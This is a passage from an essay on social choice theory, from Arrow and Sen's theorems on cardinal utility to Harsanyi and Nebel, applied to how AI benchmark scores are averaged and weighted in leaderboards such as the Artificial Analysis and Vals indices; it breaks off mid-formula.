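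### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities without comparisons between people are not enough to avoid Arrow's theorem (second row of the table). This may seem surprising, because cardinal utilities carry far more information than rankings. For example, we can tell from them that Ines's preference for the library over the pool is more than twice as strong as her preference for the pool over the car park.

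The proof uses the fact that a positive affine transformation can turn any two unequal utilities into any other two in the same order. Suppose a person's utilities for two options are p and q, with p greater than q, and we want them to be r and s, with r greater than s. We multiply by a = (r − s)/(p − q) and then add b = r − a·p. Because a is positive, this transformation loses no information about that person. For example, dividing Ines's utilities by 7 and adding 18/7 turns her 10 and 3 into 4 and 3. Her preference for the library shrinks from 7 points to 1, but the new utilities represent the same preferences.

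The rest of the argument takes four steps:

1. Take any two sets of utility functions in which each person ranks the library and the pool in the same order. The sizes of the gaps may be completely different.
2. For each person, choose a transformation that turns the first set's two numbers into the second set's. For someone who is indifferent, adding a constant is enough.
3. By invariance, the overall ranking of the library and the pool is the same before and after these transformations.
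4. The transformed utilities now match the second set for these two plans. By independence, the ranking must match as well, whatever the utilities for the car park are.

The overall ranking of the library and the pool therefore depends only on who prefers which. The same holds for every other pair of options. The rule thus uses only individual rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

The argument relies heavily on independence, which prevents the rule from considering three or more options together. Cardinal information shows up only in such comparisons. For example, the transformation that gave Ines 4 for the library and 3 for the pool gives her about 2.57 for the car park, and the gap between the library and the pool is still seven thirds of the gap between the pool and the car park.

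Someone could therefore give up independence instead of non-comparability. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, replace independence with a cardinal version and derive a complete ranking from people's preferences over lotteries alone. They first find the options and lotteries that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. They then rescale each person's utilities so that the best and worst of these for that person are one unit apart, and rank options by their average rescaled utility.

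In the town's case, only the library, the pool and lotteries between them qualify. Ines's utilities for these range over 7 points and Tom's over 6, and the library and the pool tie exactly. If a theatre worth 12 to Ines and 0 to Tom is added to the options, the ranges become 9 and 8, and the library moves ahead of the pool with a total of 1.36 against 1.33, although neither Ines nor Tom has changed their mind about the library or the pool. It would be more troubling if a bad option could have this effect, but under Gonczarowski and Segev's method, adding or removing options like the car park, which are worse for everyone than something else on offer, does not change the evaluation of the rest.

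### When the sum is the only rule left

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers found conditions in 1977 under which we have to rank options by the plain sum. They assumed that people's utilities share a unit but that each person's zero is arbitrary. They then imposed three further conditions:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The strong Pareto principle, which adds to the Pareto principle that two options are equally good if they are equally good for everyone.
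- Anonymity, under which it makes no difference who has which utility.

The example of Ines and Tom shows how the proof works. Suppose an improved pool would give Ines 4 instead of 3 and still give Tom 8, for a total of 12, the same as the library's. The zero of each person's scale is arbitrary, so we may subtract 4 from all of Ines's utilities and 2 from all of Tom's. The library now gives them 6 and 0, and the improved pool gives them 0 and 6. These are equally good by anonymity. The improved pool is better than the real one by the Pareto principle, since Ines prefers it and Tom is indifferent. The library is therefore better than the real pool.

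The argument extends to any number of people. If two options have the same total, we arrange each option's utilities from lowest to highest, which anonymity permits. We then shift each person's zero point so that the smaller of the two numbers in each position becomes 0. Repeating these steps eventually reduces both lists to zeros, so the two options are equally good. The Pareto principle then settles cases where the totals differ.

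Without unit comparability, no rule can meet all these conditions. If we could halve Ines's scale alone, the library's 6 and 0 would become 3 and 0, while the better pool would still give 0 and 6. Anonymity and the Pareto principle would then make the pool better, contradicting the tie we have just proved. Without anonymity, the library and the better pool need not tie, and one version of Roberts's results, given in Chebotarev and Shamis's survey, allows the rule to be a weighted sum.

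The theorem assumes, rather than shows, that people's units are comparable, and it also depends on our being unable to compare their levels. If we could tell whether Ines or Tom was worse off, adding 20 to Tom's utilities would lose information, and the proof would fail at the step where we shift the zeros. This extra knowledge would therefore weaken the argument for the sum.

Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that the sum is still the only rule left under full comparability if we add continuity and separability. Continuity prevents very small changes in utility from reversing a clear ranking. Separability prevents people who are unaffected by a choice from influencing it. The average of the mean and the lowest utility violates separability. It favours the pool when only Ines and Tom live in the town, but if a third resident has a utility of 0 under every plan, the lowest utility is always 0 and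 the library wins. People who care about relative positions may accept this, so they have a reason to reject separability.

If we can compare only levels of utility, we cannot use the sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that strong Pareto, anonymity and separability then leave only leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person affected, and leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off.

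Nebel raises a problem for the 1977 argument for the sum. When we treated 6 for Ines and 0 for Tom as equivalent to 0 for Ines and 6 for Tom, we exchanged their levels of utility. But the argument assumes that levels cannot be compared, so it makes no sense to say that Tom could have the level Ines had. To make the argument about well-being instead of numbers, we would have to assume that only the sizes of people's gains and losses matter, not whose they are. Nebel proves that this assumption and the strong Pareto principle together imply the sum, and considers the assumption nearly equivalent to the conclusion. This seems right, because someone who doubts that Ines's loss of 7 outweighs Tom's gain of 6 is unlikely to accept the assumption.

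Ranking plans by their totals also requires less than the word "total" suggests. We need only add up people's gains and losses between one plan and another. If the zeros are arbitrary, the library's total of 12 has no meaning by itself, so it does not show that the library produces twelve units of well-being. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has written that talk of a total presupposes numbers that we can compare between people and add. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, replies that it presupposes much more. We would have to explain what it means to combine two amounts of well-being into a third, as we can combine two lengths by laying rods end to end. The town can avoid this question because the same people live there whichever plan it chooses.

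### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

Harsanyi reached a weighted sum in 1955 by a different route, using preferences among lotteries. Mongin (1994) calls the theorem one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory. It has two premises. The first is that every individual's preferences, and also the overall ranking, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The second is Pareto indifference, under which two lotteries are equally good overall if everyone is indifferent between them. Harsanyi proved that overall utility must then have the form

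a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + aₙ·uₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the other letters are fixed numbers. Chebotarev and Shamis note that none of the weights a₁ to aₙ need be negative if we add that whatever is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall.

To see why the formula has to be a sum, suppose the town could toss a coin between the library and the pool, giving Ines an expected utility of 6.5 and Tom 5. Suppose it could also build a museum that gives them 6.5 and 5 for certain. Ines and Tom are both indifferent between the museum and the coin toss, so the two options are equally good overall. The overall ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of the library and the pool. The museum's value must therefore be halfway between them too.

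A sum passes this test, because the museum's 11.5 is halfway between the library's 12 and the pool's 11. Multiplying the two utilities fails, because it gives the library 20 and the pool 24, but the museum 32.5 instead of 22. Taking the lowest utility also fails, because it gives the library 2 and the pool 3, but the museum 5 instead of 2.5.

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. If we halve Ines's utilities and double her weight, every total stays the same. If we halve her utilities but keep the weights equal, the ranking changes and the pool comes first, yet the premises are still satisfied. "Equal weights" has no definite meaning until we know how large a unit of Ines's utility is compared with Tom's. Harsanyi did not expect to settle this with the theorem. Mongin lists a direct argument for the factual basis of interpersonal comparisons as a separate part of Harsanyi's case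 for utilitarianism.

Sen also doubted that Harsanyi's theorem was about utilitarianism. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas utilitarians need cardinal utility. The theory's utilities represent only how a person ranks lotteries, so Arrow's point about squaring the numbers applies here too, and a weighted sum of these utilities need not be a weighted sum of amounts of well-being. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend utilitarianism therefore has to show that utilities derived from lotteries measure well-being, and then find the weights.

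### A change of scale or a change in well-being

All of Sen's cases rely on invariance, which seems hard to deny. If we express the same facts in different units, the best plan should not change. But Sen noticed in 1977 that invariance requires more than this. If everyone's utility number doubles, we may have halved the unit, or everyone may really be better off. The numbers are the same either way, so a rule that uses only numbers must treat both cases alike. Sen thought this was reasonable for a change of unit but "quite a restriction" for a real increase in welfare.

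Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, developed this remark into an objection to the whole method. Their main example is easiest to follow if we measure well-being by life expectancy, as they suggest in a note. Under policy x, one person will live 40 years and another 70. Under policy y, both will live 50. Suppose we think everyone should live at least 25 years. If everyone does under both policies, we choose the policy with more years in total. Otherwise, we choose the one whose shortest life is longer.

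Both policies meet the minimum, so we choose x, which gives 110 years against 100. Now suppose a disaster halves all these lives, so that x gives 20 and 35 years and y gives 25 and 25. One person falls below the minimum under x, so we choose y. If we then record the shortened lives in half-years, the figures are again 40 and 70 for x and 50 and 50 for y, but the minimum is now 50. We should still choose y, because only the unit has changed since the disaster.

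Sen's framework does not allow this. The first and last sets of figures are identical, and independence requires identical figures to produce the same ranking. Yet our rule never depended on an arbitrary choice of unit, because we converted the minimum from years to half-years along with everything else. The framework excludes the rule because the unit is not part of the information the framework uses.

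Morreau and Weymark therefore give the rule both the utilities and the scales they are on. A scale includes an interpretation of its numbers, much as a university's grading scale might include an explanation of what a student has to do to get an A. They apply independence and the Pareto conditions only to utilities on the same scales. Invariance then determines how a ranking translates from one scale to another, but it does not restrict which ranking we start with.

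This greatly weakens the earlier theorems. In the new framework, d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions no longer single out the sum. If everyone uses the same scale, the strong Pareto principle and anonymity require only that more utility is better and that it does not matter who has it. Even ordinal, non-comparable utilities can avoid Arrow's conclusion, because the interpretations contain information that people's rankings lack.

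Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, similarly proposes that a rule should apply to quantities such as 1 util or 2 utils, where a util is a fixed amount of well-being, and not to bare numbers such as 1 and 2. We can then distinguish a real change in someone's well-being, from 1 util to 2 utils, from a change of unit that rewrites 1 util as 2 half-utils. *Ethics without numbers* goes further and applies rules directly to levels of well-being, without numbers. Invariance then becomes an ethical claim. It implies, for example, that if two options each became twice as good for everybody, their order must stay the same. That might be true, but we cannot defend it by pointing out that units are arbitrary.

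Nebel also shows that a rule can respect non-comparability without being a dictatorship. One such rule sets a level of well-being for Ines and another for Tom, and ranks plans first by how many people are above their own level. If her level is 2 and his is 5 on the scales used so far, the library puts only Ines above her level and the pool puts both above theirs, so the pool wins. If we halve Ines's scale, the number for her level becomes 1 and the pool still wins.

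This does not implicitly compare Ines with Tom. We can count how many objects are hotter than boiling water and how many are heavier than a kilogram without comparing any object's temperature with another's weight. Choosing a special level also does not give well-being a natural unit. The law of exponential decay contains a particular length of time, but we do not conclude from this that time has a natural unit.

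The same approach makes sense of Harsanyi's weights. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that they are constants with units, like a price per kilogram, rather than plain numbers. For each person, we fix a certain gain in well-being as a standard and measure that person's other gains and losses against it. If the standard for Ines is the gain we have been writing as 1, moving from the pool to the library gives her seven times her standard. This still holds if we halve her scale, because the standard becomes 0.5 and her gain becomes 3.5. A weighted sum is therefore well defined even if nobody can compare Ines's well-being with Tom's.

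These arguments refute the claim that a sum is meaningless without interpersonal comparisons. They also allow other views that the invariance conditions exclude, including some that give extra weight to the worse off even when lives can be too bad to be worth living.

But somebody still has to supply the special levels, the standards or the interpretations of the scales. Morreau and Weymark assume that we have adopted some interpretation, though they acknowledge that economists and philosophers have paid little attention to how we should interpret utilities and disagree about what well-being is. Nebel suggests that a special level could be a brute fact about which distributions of well-being are better than others.

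If we can find out how well off people are only by comparing them with one another or with how they would be under other plans, we may be unable to tell whether everyone is above a special level or everyone is below it. Nebel answers that the correct ranking need not be knowable, and that we would still know parts of it, such as when one option is better for everyone. He adds that we might judge some options directly and use those judgements to work out the rule. The first answer is reasonable in a theory of what makes one outcome better than another, but it would not help a town council choose between a library and a pool. The second could help, but only if we already have some idea of which plan is better before we apply the rule.

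Nebel also accepts that rules with fewer special constants are better, other things being equal. One extreme rule starts from purely ordinal well-being, chooses a particular utility function for each person and adds the results. Nebel calls this "grotesque" and compares it to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches. We could apply such a rule consistently, and the ranking would stay the same if masses were given in kilograms, as long as we converted them back to grams first, but we would have no reason to care about the total.

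The dispute about halving Ines's numbers is therefore a dispute about how large her standard should be. Under the original standards, Ines gains seven times her standard from the library and Tom loses six times his, so the library has the higher total. If her standard should be twice as large, she gains only three and a half times that standard, and the pool has the higher total. To choose between these standards, the council needs evidence about Ines and Tom or an ethical judgement about how much each person's gains should count.

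## From persons to tasks: does the objection carry over?

Zhang and Hardt treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. A model's score on a task replaces a voter's utility. In the running example, Exam, Coding and Proofs replace Ines and Tom, and models A, B and C replace the library, the pool and the car park.

Zhang and Hardt object to the mean score on three grounds. First, economists regard any particular scale for a person's preferences as arbitrary, and Zhang and Hardt raise the same doubt about the scale of a task's scores. Second, if the tasks' scales differ, one task can dominate the mean, although the designers meant the benchmark to represent all of them. Third, even if the scales are similar, points may be easier to gain on one task than on another, and the mean then rewards easy improvements more than hard ones.

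*Vote'n'Rank* also gives three objections to adding up scores as if they were utilities. People can often say which of two systems they prefer without being able to say by how much, so the utilities may not exist. If they exist, they have to be comparable, which is a strong assumption when a benchmark combines accuracy with the amount of computation used. Finally, it is questionable whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another.

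The worry that utilities may not exist matters little for most tasks, because every task produces a score. It is more serious for criteria such as interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings). Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that such criteria give an order but no meaningful scale of differences.

Domination by one task usually doesn't breach Arrow's ban on dictators, although Zhang and Hardt describe it that way. B beats A on both Coding and Proofs, but A's ten-point lead on Exam puts A first. Exam is still not a dictator, because B would come first if it scored two points more on Coding. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, Exam becomes a dictator only when we multiply its scores by more than 200, so that a one-point lead on Exam outweighs the largest possible combined lead on the other two tests.

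Milder domination is common. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards in pairs, and checked whether the model with the better mean also passed three tests:

- Its average lead is more than a fifth of the standard deviation of that lead across tasks.
- It wins on more than 60 per cent of the tasks.
- Removing a fifth of the tasks, or fewer, does not reverse the order.

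In more than half of the comparisons, the leading model failed at least one test, and a few unusual datasets often accounted for its lead. On MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects, failures were most frequent among the top ten models, and using all 57 subjects instead of seven did not reduce them. A's lead over B fails the first two tests because the lead is only about 0.04 standard deviations and A wins on one task out of three. A still has the higher average, so Oh's results do not make the mean wrong, but they show that we can infer little about the separate tasks from a higher average.

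Zhang and Hardt also write that Arrow's result does not apply to cardinal systems. This is true of Arrow's own theorem, but not of Sen's extension of it. If scores are as non-comparable as their objection suggests, Arrow's conclusion applies to cardinal benchmarks too.

The mean score meets Arrow's conditions but fails invariance, because halving the Exam scores reverses the ranking of A and B. Anyone who ranks models by mean score therefore assumes that a point on one task can be weighed against a point on another.

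### The argument premise by premise

We can restate the objection to the mean as an argument:

1. A ranking by mean score depends on the relative sizes of the tasks' units.
2. Nothing fixes those relative sizes, so we could rescale one task's scores alone without losing information.
3. A ranking that depends on something that nothing fixes cannot tell us which model is better.
4. Therefore a ranking by mean score cannot tell us which model is better.

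The first premise is arithmetic, and the third is reasonable. The second is true of utilities that we derive from choices, but it is doubtful for accuracies. We calculate an accuracy by counting correct answers, so halving it would misreport the count.

The choice of questions weakens this defence, because it affects the scores. Suppose Exam has 100 questions, and we add another 100 that all three models answer correctly. The Exam scores become 95, 90 and 85. The totals become 153 for A, 157 for B and 150 for C, so B comes first. Every score still comes from counting correct answers, but the gaps on Exam have halved, just as they did when the examiners marked it out of 50. Each new score is half the old one plus 50, a positive affine transformation.

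Designers make choices like this in practice. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, includes a set of research-level physics problems called CritPt v2 in its main index. It drops 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. If two models would always solve those 30, dropping them multiplies the gap between the models by 7/4, so a gap of just over six points on the full set becomes 11 points on the remaining 40. Zhang and Hardt similarly rescaled gaps in real benchmarks, shrinking them by mixing random labels into the answer keys.

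Accuracy therefore has a definite unit once we fix the set of questions. To defend that unit, we need a reason for choosing those questions.

### One user's expected result

A person who plans to use a model can provide such a reason. Suppose Mara, who is fictitious, will send a model many requests. A share w₁ of them will be like the Exam questions, a share w₂ like the Coding problems and a share w₃ like the Proofs problems. If a model's chances of success on the three kinds are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the share of her requests that it can expect to get right is

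w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + w₃·p₃.

This is a weighted mean of the accuracies. It is the plain mean if Mara's requests are split evenly among the three kinds. If some successes are worth more to her than others, we can multiply each share by the value of a success of that kind, and the formula then gives the expected value of the model's work.

The economists' objection does not apply to this sum, because nobody has to compare Mara's gains with anyone else's. She has to weigh a working program against a correct proof, but she does so within one mind, as Jevons thought people do all the time.

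The disadvantage is that the ranking is now only for Mara. Other users have other shares, and the best model depends on them:

| Shares of Exam, Coding and Proofs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 49.3 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 59.5 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 49.0 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 39.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 |

A is best for someone who mostly asks exam questions, B for someone who mostly needs code, and C for someone who mostly needs proofs, so no single leaderboard can be right for all three users.

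Halving the Exam scores affects the ranking in the same way as halving Exam's weight, so the dispute about units becomes a dispute about weights. Mara can find the right weights by counting her requests for a month, but we have no similar way to compare the size of Ines's unit of utility with Tom's.

The defence also requires the test questions to resemble the user's own. Exam gives the model four options to choose from, and few users do that. A score of 90 on Exam may therefore be a poor estimate of how often Mara will get a correct answer.

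### Metrics of different kinds

The expected-success defence works only if every score is a chance of success, but many benchmarks combine accuracy with other metrics. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of nine English-language tasks and ranked systems by the unweighted average of their scores. Five tasks use accuracy alone. Two use accuracy and F1, which combines the share of a system's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. One uses the Matthews correlation between the system's labels and the correct ones, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. On the last, systems rate how similar two sentences are, and the score is the average of two other correlation coefficients.

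The choice of metric can greatly affect a task's score. In one GLUE task, a system has to decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, and in 68 per cent of the pairs they do. A system that outputs "yes" for every pair in a set with that proportion has an accuracy of 68 and an F1 of 81. Wang and colleagues average the metrics when a task has more than one, so this system would get 74.5 for the task.

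The Matthews correlation can also change the size of a task's unit. If half of the correct answers in a yes-or-no task are "yes", and a system is right equally often about both halves, its Matthews correlation is 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. An improvement in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent then adds 10 points to the task's score if the designers use accuracy, but 20 if they use the Matthews correlation multiplied by 100. Choosing the Matthews correlation therefore doubles the task's influence on the mean.

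The exact definitions of GLUE's metrics may rule out rescaling them, but they don't justify adding the metrics together. Grams and inches have exact definitions too, and we still have no reason to care about their sum. An average of accuracies and correlations is not any user's expected rate of success, so it needs some other justification.

### Compensation between tasks

*Vote'n'Rank* raises the question of whether a model's high scores on some tasks should compensate for its low scores on others. This question would remain even if all the scores were fully comparable, because we could still rank models either by their totals or by their worst scores.

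Compensation is reasonable for Mara if her requests are separate. A failed proof means one fewer success, and an extra correct exam answer makes up for it. But suppose that each of her projects needs a fact, a program and a proof, and is worthless unless all three are right. If successes on the three parts are independent, A completes 0.90 × 0.48 × 0.10 of the projects, or 4.3 per cent. B completes 4.9 per cent and C 7.0 per cent. C is now the best model by a wide margin, although it has the lowest mean. A's strength on Exam cannot make up for its weakness on Proofs, because a correct fact is useless to her in a project with a wrong proof.

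Benchmark designers sometimes want to prevent high scores in one domain from offsetting low scores in another, but choose a rule that allows it. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives six occupational domains equal weight, although procurement and operations has 23 problems and human resources has 11. The stated reason is that an agent is ready for production only if it is competent in every domain. This is a good reason to require a minimum score in each domain, which an equally weighted average does not do. An agent that scores 0 in human resources and 60 in the other five domains gets 50 overall, the same as an agent that scores 50 in every domain.

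Designers are often stricter about letting strengths offset failures within a single test. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that Artificial Analysis includes in its index, an attempt that fails any blocking check scores 0, however good the rest of the code is. But the index averages this test with the others, so a model can make up for a low score on it with higher scores on other tests.

A rule that limits compensation can give great influence to the tasks on which a model does worst. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 problems, measures how much faster coding agents make software. It averages the speed-ups with a harmonic mean, which is the number of problems divided by the sum of the speed-ups' reciprocals, so a very low speed-up adds a very large term to the sum. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the ten worst problems contributed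 between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of that sum, depending on the agent. A ranking by this rule can therefore mostly reflect a few bad failures, though it may be right to penalise severe slowdowns. Zhang and Hardt's complaint about domination thus applies to rules other than the plain mean, and sometimes with more force.

### Ways in which tasks differ from voters

Utilitarians count everyone's utility equally because they think people matter equally, but ignoring a task does not wrong it. Fairness to people requires anonymity, one of the conditions that single out the plain sum, but it would be odd to require it for tasks. A programmer who never asks for proofs should give Proofs no weight, and one who wants only code should base the whole comparison on Coding, even though this makes Coding a dictator in the social-choice sense.

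The difference is clearest with duplicates. If two citizens have identical preferences, each still gets a vote. If a designer adds a second coding test with the same scores as Coding, the totals become 196 for A and 203 for B, so B takes the lead. If the designer duplicates Exam instead, A leads by 238 to 227. Neither duplicate adds information about the models, so a sensible method would make the two copies share a single weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) proposes such a method, which compares descriptions of the benchmarks and divides influence among those that are similar. Applying it to people would be unjust, because it would reduce a person's influence for agreeing with their neighbours.

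Tasks also have no private feelings of the kind that troubled Jevons and Robbins. Anyone with access to a task can read its questions, time people as they answer them and ask what the answers are worth. We may lack this information for a particular benchmark, but we could in principle get it.

Gordienko and colleagues argue that a benchmark's rule for combining rankings need not meet Arrow's requirement of working for every possible set of rankings, because known trade-offs make some sets more likely than others. In their study, metrics such as accuracy and speed take the place of voters. They looked for cases in which the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, in either direction, from its top-ranked model. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. This pattern held for all 57 subjects of MMLU in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models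 and metrics.

Majority voting avoids Arrow's conclusion, but only for some benchmarks. Its success there does not help to justify the mean, because majority voting uses only the order of the scores and so does not show that their units can be compared.

These differences give benchmark designers more freedom than a government has. They may drop a task, double its weight or let it decide the ranking on its own, provided the weights serve a purpose. This justification is weaker for a general leaderboard, because its readers have different purposes.

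### Four questions about comparability

With a common unit of well-being, a utilitarian can determine both how large each person's gain is and, because everyone counts equally, how much that gain should matter. For tasks, the size of a gain and its importance are separate questions. Someone who asks whether scores on two tasks are comparable may want to know whether the scores have the same unit, whether the tasks are equally difficult, whether they are equally important or whether they measure the same ability.

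A point on either Exam or Proofs is one per cent of the questions, so in that limited sense they have the same unit. They are not equally difficult for A, which gets 90 on one and 10 on the other. Their importance depends on the user. Whether they measure the same ability depends on the models, and evidence from many models would help to establish it.

People easily assume that benchmarks scored in the same unit measure the same ability. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and found that metrics with the same name often measure different things. "Accuracy" means correct classification of prompts in one benchmark, correct short factual answers in another, and obedience to explicit rules in a third. Three benchmarks report a "safety score", but one measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another whether it is safe for particular users,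 and the third whether it is safe in medicine. All these scores might be percentages, so a reader could average them without noticing that they have almost nothing else in common.

The force of Zhang and Hardt's complaint about easy gains depends on what the benchmark is used for. If Mara wants as many correct answers as possible, she has no reason to value a success more because developers found it hard to achieve. Someone who uses a benchmark to track scientific progress might value the harder success more. But a single weight for each task would not correct for difficulty, because difficulty can also vary along a task's scale. On Exam, going from 90 to 95 may be harder than going from 40 to 60.

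If several tasks measure the same ability, their mean is like an average of repeated measurements, and the weights should reflect each task's reliability, not its importance to users. If the tasks measure different abilities, the mean summarizes a bundle, and somebody has to decide what belongs in it and in what proportions. Many published indices combine tasks that differ in obvious ways, so they need a justification for which tasks they include and how much each one counts.

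### How current indices set their weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, each of four categories has a quarter of the weight:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
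| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Artificial Analysis describes the index as a measure of capabilities across tasks that reflect real-world usage. Its launch announcement contains no argument for weighting the four categories equally, and no figures on how often people use models for each kind of work. The weights matter because models rank differently on different tests. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models between them led the remaining six.

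The weights have also changed during 2026. Artificial Analysis's version history shows the categories weighted equally in January. In June the company raised the weight of agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools, to 34 per cent and cut the general category to 18 per cent. It presented this as a shift towards agentic workloads. In October the weights were equal again.

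In September, Artificial Analysis gave a further reason for its choice of weights. It doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40 per cent to make the index harder for AI companies to game, and raised it to 60 per cent in version 5. This precaution is sensible but unrelated to how important a task is. A test can gain weight because its results are more trustworthy, even if users rarely need what it measures.

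The index also has GLUE's problem of mixed metrics. Most of its scores are pass rates or marks against a list of criteria, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. At a weight of 15 per cent, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double this to 1.5 points, which is more than the published gap between the top two models in October. The company says it may change these numbers as models improve, to keep meaningful differences between them. That is a reason to choose a convenient unit, but it does not show that the unit is worth the same as a point on another test.

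Artificial Analysis's separate indices for particular professions come closer to the expected-success defence, because they weight each capability by how often it appears in real work in that field. AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether models can complete office workflows across several applications, has 35 per cent of the weight in the index for strategy and operations but 5 per cent in the legal index. This weighting is like counting Mara's requests, but the score is still not quite her expected result, because a single legal job may need several capabilities at once. For example, good reasoning does not make up for an invented case in a brief.

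Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) has a more explicit rule. It weights finance, coding, law and tax by their shares of US gross domestic product, which are about 8.0, 5.6, 1.2 and 0.5 per cent. Finance therefore has just over half of the total weight and tax about 3 per cent. Vals AI calls this a "vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy. The size of an industry does not measure how much of its work a model could do, and the coding weight uses the share of the whole information sector. But readers can see what the weights mean and decide whether they agree with them.

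The two indices can rank the same models differently. Gemini 4 Argon was seven points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October, but almost four points ahead on the Vals Index in late November. The indices use mostly different tests, so the weights may not be the main cause.

We can isolate the effect of the weights by keeping Vals AI's scores and changing only its formula. On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Vals Index with 70.1, and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 69.2. If the four sectors had equal weights, Neon would come first with 59.5, and Fable 5.2 would drop to eighth with 52.3 among the 15 models for which the page shows every component score. Fable 5.2 is slightly better than Neon in finance and clearly better in coding, but it scores only 32.1 on tax, against Neon's 54.9, and is also well behind in law. An investment bank and a firm of tax lawyers could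 reasonably choose different models based on these scores.

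## Partial comparability: which rankings survive a change of units

People can often tell that one group's losses outweigh another's gains without knowing exactly how many units of one person's utility equal one unit of another's. Sen illustrated this in his Nobel lecture with the burning of Rome under the emperor Nero. Most of us would accept that Nero gained less utility from the fire than all the other Romans together lost.

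In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen had already developed a theory of such judgements, with a continuum of assumptions between full comparability and none.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes the theory as a weighted form of utilitarianism. Each weight converts one person's units into a common unit. We do not know the exact weights, only that they belong to a certain set. Option x ranks above option y only if x has the higher weighted sum for every choice of weights in that set. If x has the higher sum for some choices and y for others, the theory does not rank the two.

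How many pairs of options we can rank depends on how much we know about the weights on people's utilities. If any positive weights are possible, we can rank only the pairs that the Pareto principle ranks, because a person who prefers y to x could have a weight large enough to put y ahead. If we know the weights exactly, we can rank every pair. If we know something about the weights but not their exact values, we can rank some pairs and not others. Learning more about the weights may let us rank more pairs, but it never reverses a ranking we already have.

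### Comparing total gains with total losses

Suppose that each person's weight can be anything from ε (the Greek letter epsilon) to 1, where ε is greater than zero. One person's unit can then be worth at most 1/ε times another's. To find out whether x is at least as good as y for all these weights, we need to check only the weights that are worst for x. They give ε to everyone who gains from having x instead of y, and 1 to everyone who loses. So x is at least as good as y for all the weights exactly when

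ε × (total gains) ≥ total losses.

The smallest ε that meets this condition is the total losses divided by the total gains. We can call it the break-even value.

If the town builds the library instead of the pool, Ines gains 7 and Tom loses 6, so the two options tie when Ines's unit is worth 6/7, or about 0.86, of Tom's. The library is certain to rank higher only if neither resident's unit is worth more than about 1.17 times the other's.

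Much rougher knowledge is enough in Nero's case. Suppose that preventing the fire would lower Nero's utility by 1,000 units and spare each of a million other Romans a loss of one unit. Preventing it would be better as long as Nero's unit were worth less than 1,000 times as much as anyone else's. Pivato gives modern examples where rough comparisons are enough, such as taking money from the very rich to help the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

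The same test works for the three AI models, with tasks in place of people:

| Comparison | Points gained | Points lost | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| A over C | 28 | 15 | 0.54 |
| B over C | 26 | 14 | 0.54 |

A stays above B only if ε is at least 0.90, which means that no task's unit can be worth more than about 1.11 times another's. A and B both stay above C until ε falls to about 0.54. Below that, the units can differ enough to put C first. For example, if we halve the scores on Exam and Coding, the totals become 79 for A, 79 for B and 80 for C.

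Our knowledge of the weights can take forms other than a single range. Suppose people disagree about how important Proofs is but agree that a point on Coding is worth at least 1.25 points on Exam. B's eight-point lead on Coding then makes up for A's ten-point lead on Exam. B also leads on Proofs, so B ranks above A however much Proofs counts.

### Zhang and Hardt's experiment

Zhang and Hardt studied how much the rankings on real benchmarks change if we replace some of the correct answers, or labels, with random ones. If a share α of a task's labels stays correct, a model that used to score s now scores

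α·s + (1 − α)·p,

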